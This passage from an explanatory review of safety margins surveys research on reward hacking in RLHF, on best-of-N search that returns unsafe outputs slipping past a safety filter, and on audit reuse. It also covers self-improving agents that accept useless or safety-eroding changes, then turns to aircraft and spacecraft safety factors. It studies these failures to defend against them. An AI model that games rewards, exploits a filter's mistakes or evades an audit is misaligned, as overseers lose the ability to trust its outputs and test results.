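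They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on three sets of reasoning problems, choosing among up to 512 answers. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers a wider range of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct.

| Test | Reward alone, best number of answers | Reward alone, 512 answers | Reward and penalty, 512 answers | Penalty alone, 512 answers |
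|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, extra optimization made results worse without the penalty and better with it. On the other two tests, the penalty recovered only part of the loss. Choosing among fewer answers with the unpenalized reward would have worked better on those tests than choosing among 512 with the penalty, though a designer would have to know in advance how many answers to use. Ignoring the reward and picking the most familiar answer worked even better. When a proxy is this misleading, a larger margin can help mainly by reducing the proxy's influence.

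Yu and colleagues also varied the penalty's share of the final score on GSM8K. With 512 answers, accuracy was 71.2% with no penalty, 76.0% at a weight of 0.4, 80.2% at 0.6, 81.0% at 0.8 and 79.8% with the penalty alone. Compared with the 0.8 weight, too little penalty lowered accuracy by up to ten points and too much lowered it by about one, but this could easily reverse with a better reward model.

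The penalty measures how unusual an answer is, not how wrong its reward is. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, incorrect answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the method flagged the answer because it lacked the required format. The penalty could also lower the rank of a correct answer written in an unusual style. The predictor's accuracy also has to be limited. Larger predictors matched the reward model's features more closely but led to slightly worse choices, probably because they predicted unfamiliar answers well too.

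In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea during reinforcement learning. They train a reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences, then use its remaining internal features to measure how far each answer lies from the starting model's answers. The distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking tended to be clear outliers. Penalizing the distance left the language model freer to change its wording than ordinary KL regularization did. Miao and colleagues prove that this penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in that feature space.

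The distance can also help a designer decide when to stop training. If the features follow a normal distribution, the designer can calculate the probability that an ordinary answer would be at least as far out as a given answer, and flag the answer if that probability is below 1%. A rising share of flagged answers is a reason to stop. But once training penalizes the distance, a low share is weaker evidence that the answers are ordinary, because the model has learned to keep the distance small.

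### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the estimated value by a number that grows with uncertainty:

estimated value / (1 + λ × (weighted disagreement among value estimates + weighted disagreement among annotators)).

The main tests used small grid worlds instead of language models. An agent had to reach a goal worth 10, but it could collect a false reward of 4 by visiting trap squares that the true objective penalized. On a 10 × 10 grid, discounting reduced trap visits by 93.6% compared with a standard learner. On a 6 × 6 grid, it raised the average true return from −19.8 to −4.0.

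On the larger grid, the agent's average apparent reward was 1.23, compared with about 166 for the standard learner. Most of that difference was false reward from the traps, which the method was meant to avoid. But the low average also suggests that the agent seldom reached the goal, and its true return was still negative, at −4.0.

The simulation also made the traps easy to detect. Singha programmed three artificial annotators, one of which gave highly erratic scores at exactly the trap squares, but real annotators might all be fooled in the same way. On the small grid, the agent visited traps about four times per episode without using the annotators' disagreement and almost never when using it. Singha attributes the difference partly to "spurious agreement" among the value estimates, the same weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues found in reward models.

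Division also works only for positive values. Suppose one action is certainly worth −6 and another has an estimated value of −10 with enough uncertainty to double the divisor. The second action's score becomes −5, so the rule picks the worse and less certain action. This is a serious problem for language models because reward models trained on comparisons have no fixed zero. Subtracting a penalty avoids the problem.

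### Does early caution make later training worse?

These methods all apply pessimism while the language model optimizes the reward. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) test pessimism at an earlier stage. They first trained Qwen3-14B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Its coefficient β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. They then trained each resulting model further against the average score of three small reward models, and compared this score with accuracy on GSM8K.

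Their measure of damage adds up, over the second stage, the amount by which the proxy's relative improvement exceeded the true one.

| β in the first stage | Total damage |
|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 |

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that more conservative offline training leads to more reward hacking. If so, a margin added at one stage could undermine the next stage.

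The evidence is weak because it comes from only three settings, and three unrelated numbers would come out in increasing order one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues report this perfect ranking as statistically significant, but three points are too few to establish significance. They also fit a curve with three adjustable parameters to the three results and use it to recommend a safe limit for β. As they acknowledge, such a curve can pass through all the points whether or not the relationship is real.

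The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the measurements either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes the model's answers less varied, which pushes them outside the reward models' training data. But entropy, their measure of variety, was between about 0.81 and 0.82 at all three settings after the first stage. During the second stage, the most conservative model gained a little entropy, and its answers were slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the other models' answers were. The proof in the appendix shows entropy rising with β, which contradicts the proposition it is meant to support. Disagreement among the reward models did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, though this is again a trend across three points.

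The damage measure may have produced the ranking. It divides each reward by its starting value plus a tiny constant, so a starting value near zero makes the result extremely large. In the run with the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million. If the measured accuracy started at zero, a later accuracy of 36% would produce such a number. A negative gap means that true performance improved more than the proxy did, relative to their starting values. The total counts only positive gaps, so it omits these extreme negative values, and the remaining numbers are hard to compare between runs.

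Finally, Sahoo and colleagues also made the second stage's penalty for moving away from the DPO model proportional to β. The three runs therefore differed in both stages, so the results can't isolate the effect of the first.

Caution in one stage may give little protection in the next, since the second stage optimizes a different proxy with its own errors. To test this, researchers would need to hold the second stage's penalty fixed, repeat each setting with several random seeds, and report the accuracy and the proxy reward without dividing by their starting values.

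## Searching among outputs that pass a safety filter

Designers who distrust a reward model can also put a separate learned safety filter in front of it. The system writes N answers to a prompt, discards any that the filter scores below a threshold, and returns the remaining answer with the highest learned reward. If the filter rejects all N, the system returns nothing. Raising the threshold adds margin because each answer then needs a higher safety score to pass.

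*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that picking the highest-reward output among those that pass a safety filter can become less safe as the number of samples, N, grows, even though the filter never changes. The paper uses the term *safety hacking* for returning an output that passes the filter but violates the true safety requirement. The filter first accepts some unsafe outputs by mistake. The search for the highest reward can then make an unsafe output more likely to be returned, because reward overoptimization favours the outputs that the reward model overrates most, and those may be the unsafe ones.

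### How search finds the filter's mistakes

A toy problem from Wachi and colleagues has three kinds of output. Its filter accepts any output that scores at least 0.80, and the learned reward is the true reward plus a normally distributed error.

| Kind of output | Share of all outputs | Filter score | True reward | Standard deviation of reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, accepted | 39% | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
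| Unsafe, accepted | 1% | 0.90 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Rejected | 60% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The unsafe outputs are 1% of everything the system writes and 2.5% of what the filter accepts. At N = 1, the reward doesn't affect which output is returned, and 2.3% of the returned outputs in the simulation were unsafe. At N = 8,192, 99.96% were unsafe, and the average true reward had fallen from 0.79 to 0.20.

A rough calculation explains the reversal. Among 8,192 outputs, the filter accepts about 3,200 safe ones and 82 unsafe ones. The best of 3,200 normal draws is about 3.6 standard deviations above average, so the top safe output scores about 0.8 + 0.2 × 3.6 = 1.5. The best of 82 draws is about 2.4 standard deviations above average, so the top unsafe output scores about 0.2 + 1.0 × 2.4 = 2.6. The unsafe outputs are rarer and worse on average, but their reward errors are five times as large. The same approach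 gives an unsafe rate of about 14% at N = 100 and 69% at N = 1,000.

The general condition concerns the upper tails of the two groups' rewards. Suppose there is a reward level t, which may rise with N, such that

N × P(safe, accepted and reward above t) → 0, and N × P(unsafe, accepted and reward above t) → ∞.

Suppose the errors are normally distributed and the true rewards have a limited range. If the errors have a wider spread among unsafe outputs than among safe ones, the chance of returning an unsafe output approaches 1 as N grows, however rare unsafe outputs are.

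Changing the toy problem confirmed that a large N is harmless by itself. When the unsafe outputs had the same error spread as the safe ones, the unsafe rate fell to zero by N = 32. With a spread of 0.6 instead of 1.0, the unsafe rate was 70% at N = 8,192. Picking at random from the accepted set kept the rate near 2.5% at every N.

Search can select unsafe outputs even when the filter and the reward model are accurate on average. Suppose the system writes one safe output 99.9% of the time and one unsafe output 0.1% of the time, the filter accepts both, and the reward model rates the unsafe one slightly higher. The filter and the reward model are almost perfect on average, but the system returns the unsafe output whenever it appears among the N samples. At N = 3,000, that happens 95% of the time.

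### Raising the threshold

In the toy problem, the filter scores unsafe outputs 0.90 and safe ones 0.95, so raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.92 rejects every unsafe output while still passing every safe one.

If the two scores were reversed, a threshold of 0.92 would remove all the safe outputs, so the system would return only unsafe ones, even at N = 1. The filter would reject 99% of outputs instead of 60%, which a designer could easily mistake for greater safety. A stricter threshold helps only if unsafe outputs that pass the filter tend to score lower than safe ones.

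Even a good threshold may be too loose for a long search. Suppose it removes 90% of the unsafe outputs and none of the safe ones. Contamination falls to about 0.26%, but by the calculation above, the system would still return an unsafe output about half the time at N = 8,192. The right threshold therefore depends on N. To choose it, a designer needs trusted safety labels for a sample of accepted outputs, especially those with high learned rewards, since the search will pick from them.

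### Limiting the amplification

Designers can also restrict how strongly the reward influences the choice. Wachi and colleagues measure this influence with a coverage coefficient, C. They divide each output's probability under the selection rule by its probability under a random choice from the accepted set, then average this ratio over the outputs the rule returns. C is 1 for random choice and at least 100 for a rule that always chooses from one particular 1% of the accepted set.

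If p is the unsafe share of the accepted set, the chance of returning an unsafe output is at most

p + √((C − 1) × p × (1 − p)).

With p = 1% and C = 2, the limit is 1% + 9.95%, or about 11%, for any N. A rule can reach this limit by picking each unsafe output about eleven times as often as random choice would, and each safe one about 10% less often. Because of the square root, cutting contamination a hundredfold, to 0.01%, lowers the limit only to about 1%.

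This control can't remove contamination. Even at C = 1, the system returns unsafe outputs at the rate p, because it can't distinguish unsafe accepted outputs from safe ones. Only a better filter or a well-chosen threshold can reduce p.

To keep C low, Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling, or cPes. It clips the rewards to a fixed range and picks an accepted output at random, giving more weight to higher rewards. A setting β limits C to at most 1 plus the range divided by β. In the toy problem, with a range of 4 and β = 1, between 1.5% and 2.4% of the returned outputs were unsafe at every N. The formula's upper limit for those settings is 34%, far above the observed rates. At N = 8,192, the unsafe rate rose to 4.2% with β = 0.1 and 15.2% with β = 0.02.

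### Experiments with language models

Wachi and colleagues then tested the full system on 714 harmful prompts, with 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used Llama Guard 3 as the filter, with a threshold of 0.95, and treated the HarmBench classifier's labels as the ground truth for which answers were unsafe. They ranked the accepted answers with Beaver, the reward model from Safe RLHF, and then with Skywork, a newer reward model. In a third test, they replaced Llama Guard 3 with ShieldGemma.

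The last two columns split the unsafe rate at N = 256 by cause. Either the filter accepted no safe answers, or it accepted at least one but an accepted unsafe answer had a higher reward. The rates exclude prompts for which the filter rejected every answer.

| Filter and reward model | Unsafe at N = 1 | Unsafe at N = 256 | No safe answer available | Unsafe answer ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
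| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

As N grew, the rate of unsafe answers rose with Beaver as the reward model and fell with Skywork, although the filter's decisions were the same in both cases. Beaver gave its highest scores to unsafe answers more often than Skywork did. Even so, the increase was far smaller than in the toy problem. With Llama Guard and Beaver, the rate at N = 1, before any ranking, was already two-thirds of the rate at N = 256, so on these prompts a better filter could have prevented more harm than searching less.

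Limiting the search can make unsafe answers more common. With Skywork at N = 256, cPes returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the highest reward. When the reward model happens to rank safe answers first, weakening its influence removes some protection. The HarmBench classifier is a learned model, so these rates may include its mistakes.

Training the model against the filter may not solve the problem either, because penalizing what a monitor detects can reduce detection without reducing the behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) raises this risk for published detection methods.

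### Repeated attempts at an audit

Sampling N outputs creates N chances for an unsafe one to pass the filter. Developers create the same problem when they resubmit whole systems to an audit, because the audit's guarantee covers only one submission. If ten unsafe candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

The simplest correction, used in the insulin experiment, divides the permitted error among the attempts. With ten attempts, each test is allowed a 0.5% chance of error. For the chatbot with 1,000 audit questions, the maximum number of harmful answers drops from 38 to 32. A chatbot with a true harm rate of 2.8% would then pass any one attempt about 81% of the time, down from 97%, so developers who want the same chance of passing have to train with a larger margin.

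On the other hand, a developer who can try again has a better fallback than one who can't, so the expected-value rule for choosing margins favours a smaller margin on early attempts.

If the number of attempts isn't known in advance, the auditor can allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first, 1.25% for the second, and half as much for each one after that. The total never exceeds 5%, but later candidates face increasingly strict tests. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses a similar schedule for agents that modify themselves, giving each test a smaller share of one error budget. The paper acknowledges that its method may keep rejecting changes indefinitely.

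### The reusable holdout

Ten fresh audits of the chatbot would take 10,000 questions, so developers have a reason to reuse one set. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how badly this can mislead them. It simulates an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Every example had 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst picked features that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those whose correlations also held up in the held-out set, and combined them. With 500 features to select, the classifier scored more than 63% on the held-out set, because the analyst had already used that set to confirm the individual features.

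The damage depends on how much the audit reveals. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) points out that if the past audit results fit into k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories, so a correction can cover every candidate that any of those histories would lead to.

Suppose the chatbot's auditor reports only "pass" or "fail", and the developer stops at the first pass. A tenth attempt can then happen only after nine failures, so the audit questions can't influence which ten candidates the developer would submit, and testing each at 0.5% is valid even on the same 1,000 questions. If the developer continues after a pass, each result can lead to either of two next candidates, and ten attempts could involve any of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 candidates. Each must then be tested at about 0.005%. In standard errors, the audit's allowance grows from 1.6 for a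 single attempt to 2.6 for ten that stop at the first pass, and to 3.9 for ten that don't.

Thresholdout, the main method of Dwork and colleagues, can report numbers as well. For each quantity the analyst asks about, it does the following.

1. Compute the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the method adds random noise, return the training average.
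3. Otherwise, return the held-out average plus random noise.

If the training result was sound, the analyst learns only that the two averages roughly agree. Otherwise, the analyst gets a corrected figure with noise that hides the influence of any single record. SNPL uses the same privacy technique to choose policies.

The guarantee lasts until the number of failed checks reaches roughly the square of the number of held-out records, so doubling the held-out set allows about four times as many failures. Hardt (2015), one of the inventors, gives the same limit in a blog post also titled *The reusable holdout*. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout stopped the overfitting, but its threshold of 0.04 meant a reported accuracy could be off by up to four percentage points. A developer who has to clear a fixed limit would need extra margin to cover that error.

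*The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes an alternative that returns only yes-or-no answers and works for a wider class of hypotheses. Another approach, the Ladder, releases a new score only when it clearly beats the best so far. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) tested these kinds of defences against a program that adapted a model to the audit scores. The attack succeeded in all 20 runs when the audit reused one set and released plain scores. It failed in all 20 with the Ladder, and also when each score came from a fresh subsample.

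### Agents that choose their own updates

Self-improving agents routinely make repeated attempts. Many use a greedy rule, as in Hu and Tang's experiments, keeping any change to their instructions or code that raises the score on a small, reused test set.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small Qwen models, with 40 reused questions and no real improvement available. The agents accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of those changes did not help on 120 fresh questions. *Masked Erosion* (2026) reports that a greedy rule accepted 40% of edits that changed nothing, compared with 1.3% for a test that compares the two versions task by task. This matters for safety because deleting a redundant safeguard may also leave every test result unchanged.

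PACE replaces the greedy rule with a betting test. It starts with a stake of 1 and considers only the questions on which the old and new versions differ. It multiplies the stake by 1.5 whenever the new version is right and by 0.5 whenever the old one is. The agent adopts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. A change with no real benefit has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that threshold. This limit applies to each change separately, so 100 useless proposals could still produce five false acceptances on average. It also doesn't formally cover reusing questions to generate later proposals.

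*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a method that instead limits the expected share of accepted changes that do serious damage. Each test can use part of the remaining error budget, multiplied by one more than the number of changes accepted so far, so every acceptance makes later tests easier to pass. The guarantee depends on an assumption about how much reusing test questions inflates the scores.

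The table averages results over three benchmarks and two language models, with five runs of 30 rounds for each combination. Both versions of SGM limit the chance of any false acceptance in the whole run.

| Acceptance rule | Accepted changes that didn't help | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 24.8 |
| SGM, Hoeffding version | 0% | 2.8 |
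| SGM, Bernstein version | no changes accepted | 0 |

The strictest rules blocked almost all the improvement. The greedy rule ended only about a point behind TRUST, a difference that could easily be noise, so most of its mistakes must have been small or temporary. But its largest drop during a run averaged 5.0 points, compared with less than 0.1 for TRUST, which matters if people are using the agent during the run. TRUST also did much better than its guarantee, which at these settings allowed up to 30% of accepted changes to lower the score by ten points or more.

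An average score can hide new failures on individual tasks. *SAGE* (2026) therefore compares versions item by item and gives extra weight to failures on items that used to work. This method, like any acceptance rule, still can't detect failures that the tests don't cover.

### Passing public tests and failing hidden ones

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed programs that language models repeatedly rewrote to make them cheaper to run. In one task, the program had to get a simulated user's consent before acting. Asking was expensive, and the program could reuse consent only while it remained valid. In each generation a model proposed two revisions, and the cheapest version that passed public tests became the next program. Hidden tests measured safety but did not affect the choice.

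For the first three generations, the public tests covered only four of the eight kinds of situation. By generation 3, the programs in the consent task cost 71% less to run than the originals, but only 15.3% of them were safe on the hidden tests. One recorded program kept acting after the user withdrew consent.

The public tests covered all eight kinds from generation 4 onward, yet only 33.3% of the programs were safe at generation 12. The fuller tests detected failures, but when the current program and both revisions failed, the system kept running the current one. When the models revised the original, correct program each time instead of the latest one, 90.3% of the final programs were safe.

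Using the full tests from the start worked much better. All 288 final programs across the study's four tasks were fully correct on the hidden tests, and they cost 43% less to run than the originals. With the partial tests at first, the final programs cost 61% less, but only 193 of the 288 were fully correct. Returning to an earlier program that passed the current checks, whenever no new one did, worked equally well. These savings exclude the cost of testing. The hidden tests were new examples of the same eight kinds of situation, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

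In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the authorization rules partway through, which made some programs that had passed every test unsafe. Systems that ranked programs by their old scores ended with an unsafe program in 22 of 48 histories, although the archive in each of those histories contained a correct alternative. Rescoring the archived programs with tests for the new rules reduced the 22 to zero, as measured by those tests. On independently designed combinations of events, three of the 48 final programs were still unsafe after rescoring, compared with 25 under the old scores.

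Old test results also don't reliably identify a safe program to fall back on. In a related experiment with 72 histories, Zhang and colleagues examined the most recent program in each history that had passed all the old tests. Under the new rules, 20 of these programs were unsafe and another 15 made other mistakes, while all 72 original programs still worked correctly.

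## Safety factors and test margins in engineering

An aircraft manufacturer can't run the final strength test on dozens of candidate wings, because each test takes a full-size airframe and may break it. Engineers instead use the design's calculated strength as a proxy, removing as much weight as the calculations allow, and then audit the result by bending a real wing with hydraulic jacks.

### Limit load and ultimate load

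The *limit load* is the largest load that engineers expect a structure to meet in service. For airliners, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires a factor of safety of 1.5, unless another rule applies, so the *ultimate load* is 1.5 times the limit load. An airliner must withstand its limit load without harmful permanent deformation and hold its ultimate load for at least three seconds without breaking. The 1.5 factor was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code.

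The limit load is already well above everyday loads. The journalist Dominic Gates reported that Boeing's ultimate-load test of the 787 simulated a manoeuvre at 3.75 g (3.75 times the force of gravity). The limit was therefore 2.5 g, while passengers in normal flight feel at most about 1.3 g.

Engineers also calculate a *margin of safety*,

strength / (limit load × factor of safety) − 1.

If the limit load is 100 tonnes, the factor of 1.5 means the structure must carry 150. If it can carry 165, its margin of safety is 165/150 − 1, or 10%. The factor of 1.5 is part of the audit. The margin of safety is whatever the designers add beyond that, so it plays the same role as the margin added to a training proxy. The rules require only that the margin of safety not be negative.

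### What the factor of 1.5 covers

*The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014) traces the 1.5 factor to the US Air Corps, which adopted it for tail loads in 1930 and made it a general design requirement in 1934. Engineers had noticed that aircraft with roughly that much extra strength were flying safely, but they did not derive the number from a calculation of risk and had no statistics to support it.

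Raju, Stadler and colleagues (2012) give a different history in another NASA paper, *White Paper on Factors of Safety*. They call the 1.5 "arbitrary" and link it to 17ST, a common aluminium alloy of the time, which they say broke at 1.5 times the stress that permanently deformed it. Modlin and Zipay reject this explanation. They reproduce a 1940 table in which the ratio for ordinary 17ST sheet is 1.72, and point out that the factor was already in use when an alloy with a ratio near 1.5 arrived.

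The two papers also disagree about what the safety factor is for. Raju and colleagues think it covers errors in the structural analysis and variations in materials and workmanship, but not uncertainty about external loads. Modlin and Zipay think it mainly covers loads above the limit, and that analysts must not rely on it to cover modelling errors.

The same margin can't fully cover both errors in the load and errors in the strength. Suppose a wing's calculated strength is exactly 1.5 times the limit load. If a gust pushes the load 20% above the limit and the wing is 20% weaker than calculated, the load equals the strength and no margin is left. A loads engineer and a stress analyst therefore can't each count on the whole 50%. The regulation applies the factor to external loads, which supports Modlin and Zipay's reading, but extra strength helps against either error.

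Aircraft do encounter loads above their design limit. In 1985, a Boeing 747SP lost 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, and the people on board felt as much as 5 g before the crew regained control. In 1966, a Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in a gust far beyond its design limit. Modlin and Zipay collected many such incidents and believe the safety factor probably saved several of the surviving aircraft, but their list can't show how many of these would have broken up with a factor of 1.4.

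### The A380 and 777 wings

On 14 February 2006, Airbus tested the wing of its A380 in Toulouse. AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reported that the wing had already withstood limit load and engineers were increasing the load toward the ultimate. According to AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?*, the wing broke between the inner and outer engine mounts at 1.45 times limit load, 3.3% short of ultimate load. In HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests*, Airbus engineering executive Alain Garcia gave only a range, from 1.45 to 1.5.

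Airbus did not repeat the test on a second wing. Flight International reported that Noël Forgeard, who ran Airbus's parent company, told reporters that Airbus had enough evidence that the wing was good and might add some minor local reinforcement. The reinforcement weighed about 30 kg, and regulators certified the aircraft that December. The case for the reinforced wing therefore depended on calculations, which were more trustworthy than before because engineers could check them against a measured failure.

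The Boeing 777's wings did better in a 1995 test. Boeing kept increasing the load after the wings had met the requirement, and they broke at 154% of limit load, according to Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*. That is a margin of safety of 2.7% over the requirement.

Excess strength adds weight, which the aircraft carries on every flight. Modlin and Zipay quote a formula, based on aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, in which structural weight is proportional to the factor of safety raised to the power 0.604. Lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 would save about 4% of the structural weight. Building an entire structure to 1.54 instead of 1.5 would add 1.6%. The actual increase for the 777 may have been different, because other requirements, such as fatigue resistance, also determine how thick the parts have to be.

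By the same formula, strengthening the A380's entire structure from a safety factor of 1.45 to 1.5 would have added about two tonnes for every 100 tonnes of structure. Airbus needed to add only 30 kg because the test had shown where the wing was weak.

A wing can fall 3% short of its required strength without anyone making an unusual mistake. Suppose the calculations are right on average, but each part's true strength differs from its calculated strength by a random error with a standard deviation of 2%. Suppose also that weight-saving has left ten parts with calculated margins of exactly zero. The wing breaks at its weakest part, which will on average be about 3% below its calculated strength, so the wing would break at around 1.45 times limit load. This is a form of the optimizer's curse, because removing spare weight leaves many parts that are strong enough only if the calculations are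 right. For a 95% chance of passing, each of the ten parts would need a margin of safety of about 5%.

Whether that margin justifies its added weight depends on the consequences of failing a test. The consequences were minor for Airbus. They were greater for Boeing when the join between the 787's wing and body failed in an earlier test. The damaged area was only a few square inches, but the repair required new fittings at 34 places, according to Aerospace Testing International. Boeing retested the join in November 2009, two weeks before the first flight, and the aircraft passed its ultimate-load test the following March. Boeing stopped that test at 1.5 times limit load and eased the wings back down, so the test didn't measure how much excess strength they have.

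### Designing with and without a test

Spacecraft builders usually work with a factor of 1.4. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) offers two ways to test a metal structure. In the prototype approach, engineers build a copy that will never fly and load it to 1.4 times the limit load. The design factor is also 1.4, so NASA requires no margin beyond the test load.

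In the protoflight approach, engineers test the structure that will fly, but only to 1.2 times the limit load. NASA requires them to design it to withstand 1.25 times the limit load without permanent deformation, because a failed test would damage the flight hardware. The difference of about 4% is a margin in the strict sense. The margin is much larger where calculations are less reliable. Around joints and changes of thickness in safety-critical composite structures, the design factor is 2.0, although the prototype test still goes only to 1.4.

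Structures that nobody will test need larger factors. The table compares ultimate factors from several sources. The first row is from a standard used by NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, the second is from Raju and colleagues' list of factors for Swift, a NASA space observatory, and the third is from the *Mechanical Specification* of Sandia, a US national laboratory.

| Structure | With a test | By analysis alone | Ratio |
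|---|---|---|---|
| Metal, Goddard | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.86 |
| Swift observatory | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.43 |
| Metal, Sandia | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| Unpressurized glass on robotic missions, NASA | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.67 |
| Crew modules with higher pressure outside than inside, NASA | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.33 |

A test allows a smaller design factor because a structure that is weaker than calculated will probably fail on the ground, where engineers can repair it. Without a test, the design factor has to cover the error in the calculation by itself. Suppose the true strength differs from the calculated strength with a standard deviation of 20%, and the designer wants to be 99% sure that the structure can really carry 1.4 times the limit load. The calculated strength then has to be

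1.4 / (1 − 2.33 × 0.20) ≈ 2.6

times the limit load, which happens to be Goddard's factor. A factor of 2.0 would be enough if the standard deviation were 13%. NASA's engineers didn't derive their factors this way. Raju and colleagues describe the basis as judgment and experience, but the calculation shows how accurate an analysis has to be for these numbers to make sense.

NASA's agency-wide standard gives no general analysis-only factor for metal structures, even though Raju and colleagues had recommended adding one. Engineers who want to skip the test have to justify each case, for example by showing that the loads follow a simple path through the structure or that a very similar structure has passed a test. A larger factor is not sufficient justification. According to Modlin and Zipay, engineers on the Space Shuttle programme first accepted the popular factor of 2.0 for small modifications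 to Air Force payloads that had already passed strength tests. It was later used for structures that had never been strength tested, so the original justification no longer applied.

Tests can reveal systematic errors that better statistics on past loads would not. For example, thin-walled cylinders buckle at lower loads than the theory for perfect cylinders predicts. Designers correct for this by multiplying the prediction by a "knockdown factor" based on past tests. The factor is reliable only to the extent that the new cylinder resembles the ones tested, and NASA warns that the usual factor of 0.65 for composite cylinders may not be cautious enough for some newer designs.

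A passing test result can also become outdated. Raju and colleagues note that engineers often calculate a structure's strength only once, although corrosion, wear and careless maintenance can weaken it. They recommend rechecking the margins throughout the structure's life.

### Guard bands

Many audits measure a product without breaking it. Inspectors can allow for measurement error with the guard band described in JCGM's guide, which moves the acceptance limit inside the tolerance limit. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), written for testing laboratories, define the guard band's width as the tolerance limit minus the acceptance limit. Kiwa, a testing company, uses a width of twice the standard uncertainty, which limits the risk of false acceptance to 2.3%.

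Suppose a car may emit at most 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, and the test has a standard uncertainty of 4 milligrams per kilometre. With a guard band of 8, the acceptance limit is 72, so a car that measures 75 fails. If all true values near 75 were equally likely before the test, there is an 89% chance that the car meets the legal limit and was wrongly rejected. The next table shows how the guard band changes the chance of passing.

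| True emissions (mg/km) | Chance of passing, no guard band | Chance of passing, guard band of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | over 99% | 96% |
| 70 | 99% | 69% |
| 75 | 89% | 23% |
| 80 | 50% | 2.3% |

To have a 95% chance of passing, a manufacturer needs the car's true emissions to be about 65.4 milligrams, which is 6.6 below the inspector's acceptance limit. This margin is in addition to the inspector's 8 milligrams, which protect the public from cars that are too dirty. A more accurate instrument reduces both margins. If the standard uncertainty were 2, the acceptance limit would rise to 76 and the manufacturer's target to 72.7. ILAC notes that regulators often require accurate instruments instead of a guard band, for instance by limiting the uncertainty to a fifth of the largest permitted error.

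A guard band can also extend past the limit, in favour of the person or company under test. The World Anti-Doping Agency allows a laboratory to report a violation only if the reading is more than 1.645 standard uncertainties above the threshold. This protects athletes from false accusations, but some who are slightly over the threshold will go unreported. Police make the same choice when they decide how far above the speed limit a radar reading must be before they issue a ticket.

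### Factors based on reliability

A fixed factor of safety treats a steady, well-measured load like an erratic one. In *reliability-based design*, engineers describe the load and the strength with probability distributions and make the structure strong enough that the load rarely exceeds the strength. If both are independent and normally distributed, the probability of failure is

Φ(−(S − L) / √(σ_S² + σ_L²)),

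where S and L are the average strength and load, and σ_S and σ_L are their standard deviations.

Suppose the average load is 100 and the average strength is 150. If both standard deviations are 10, about one part in 5,000 fails. If both are 20, about one in 26 fails, although the ratio of strength to load is still 1.5. With the larger standard deviations, the average strength would have to be 200 to make the parts as reliable as in the first case.

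Raju and colleagues see great promise in this approach because a fixed factor can make some parts needlessly heavy without making the whole vehicle more reliable. The designers of the Shuttle's external fuel tank partly followed this approach, using a factor of 1.25 for steady, predictable loads such as weight and constant thrust, 1.4 for other loads, and a weighted average for some combinations. NASA still prefers fixed factors, which it considers adequate based on experience, and approves probabilistic criteria only case by case.

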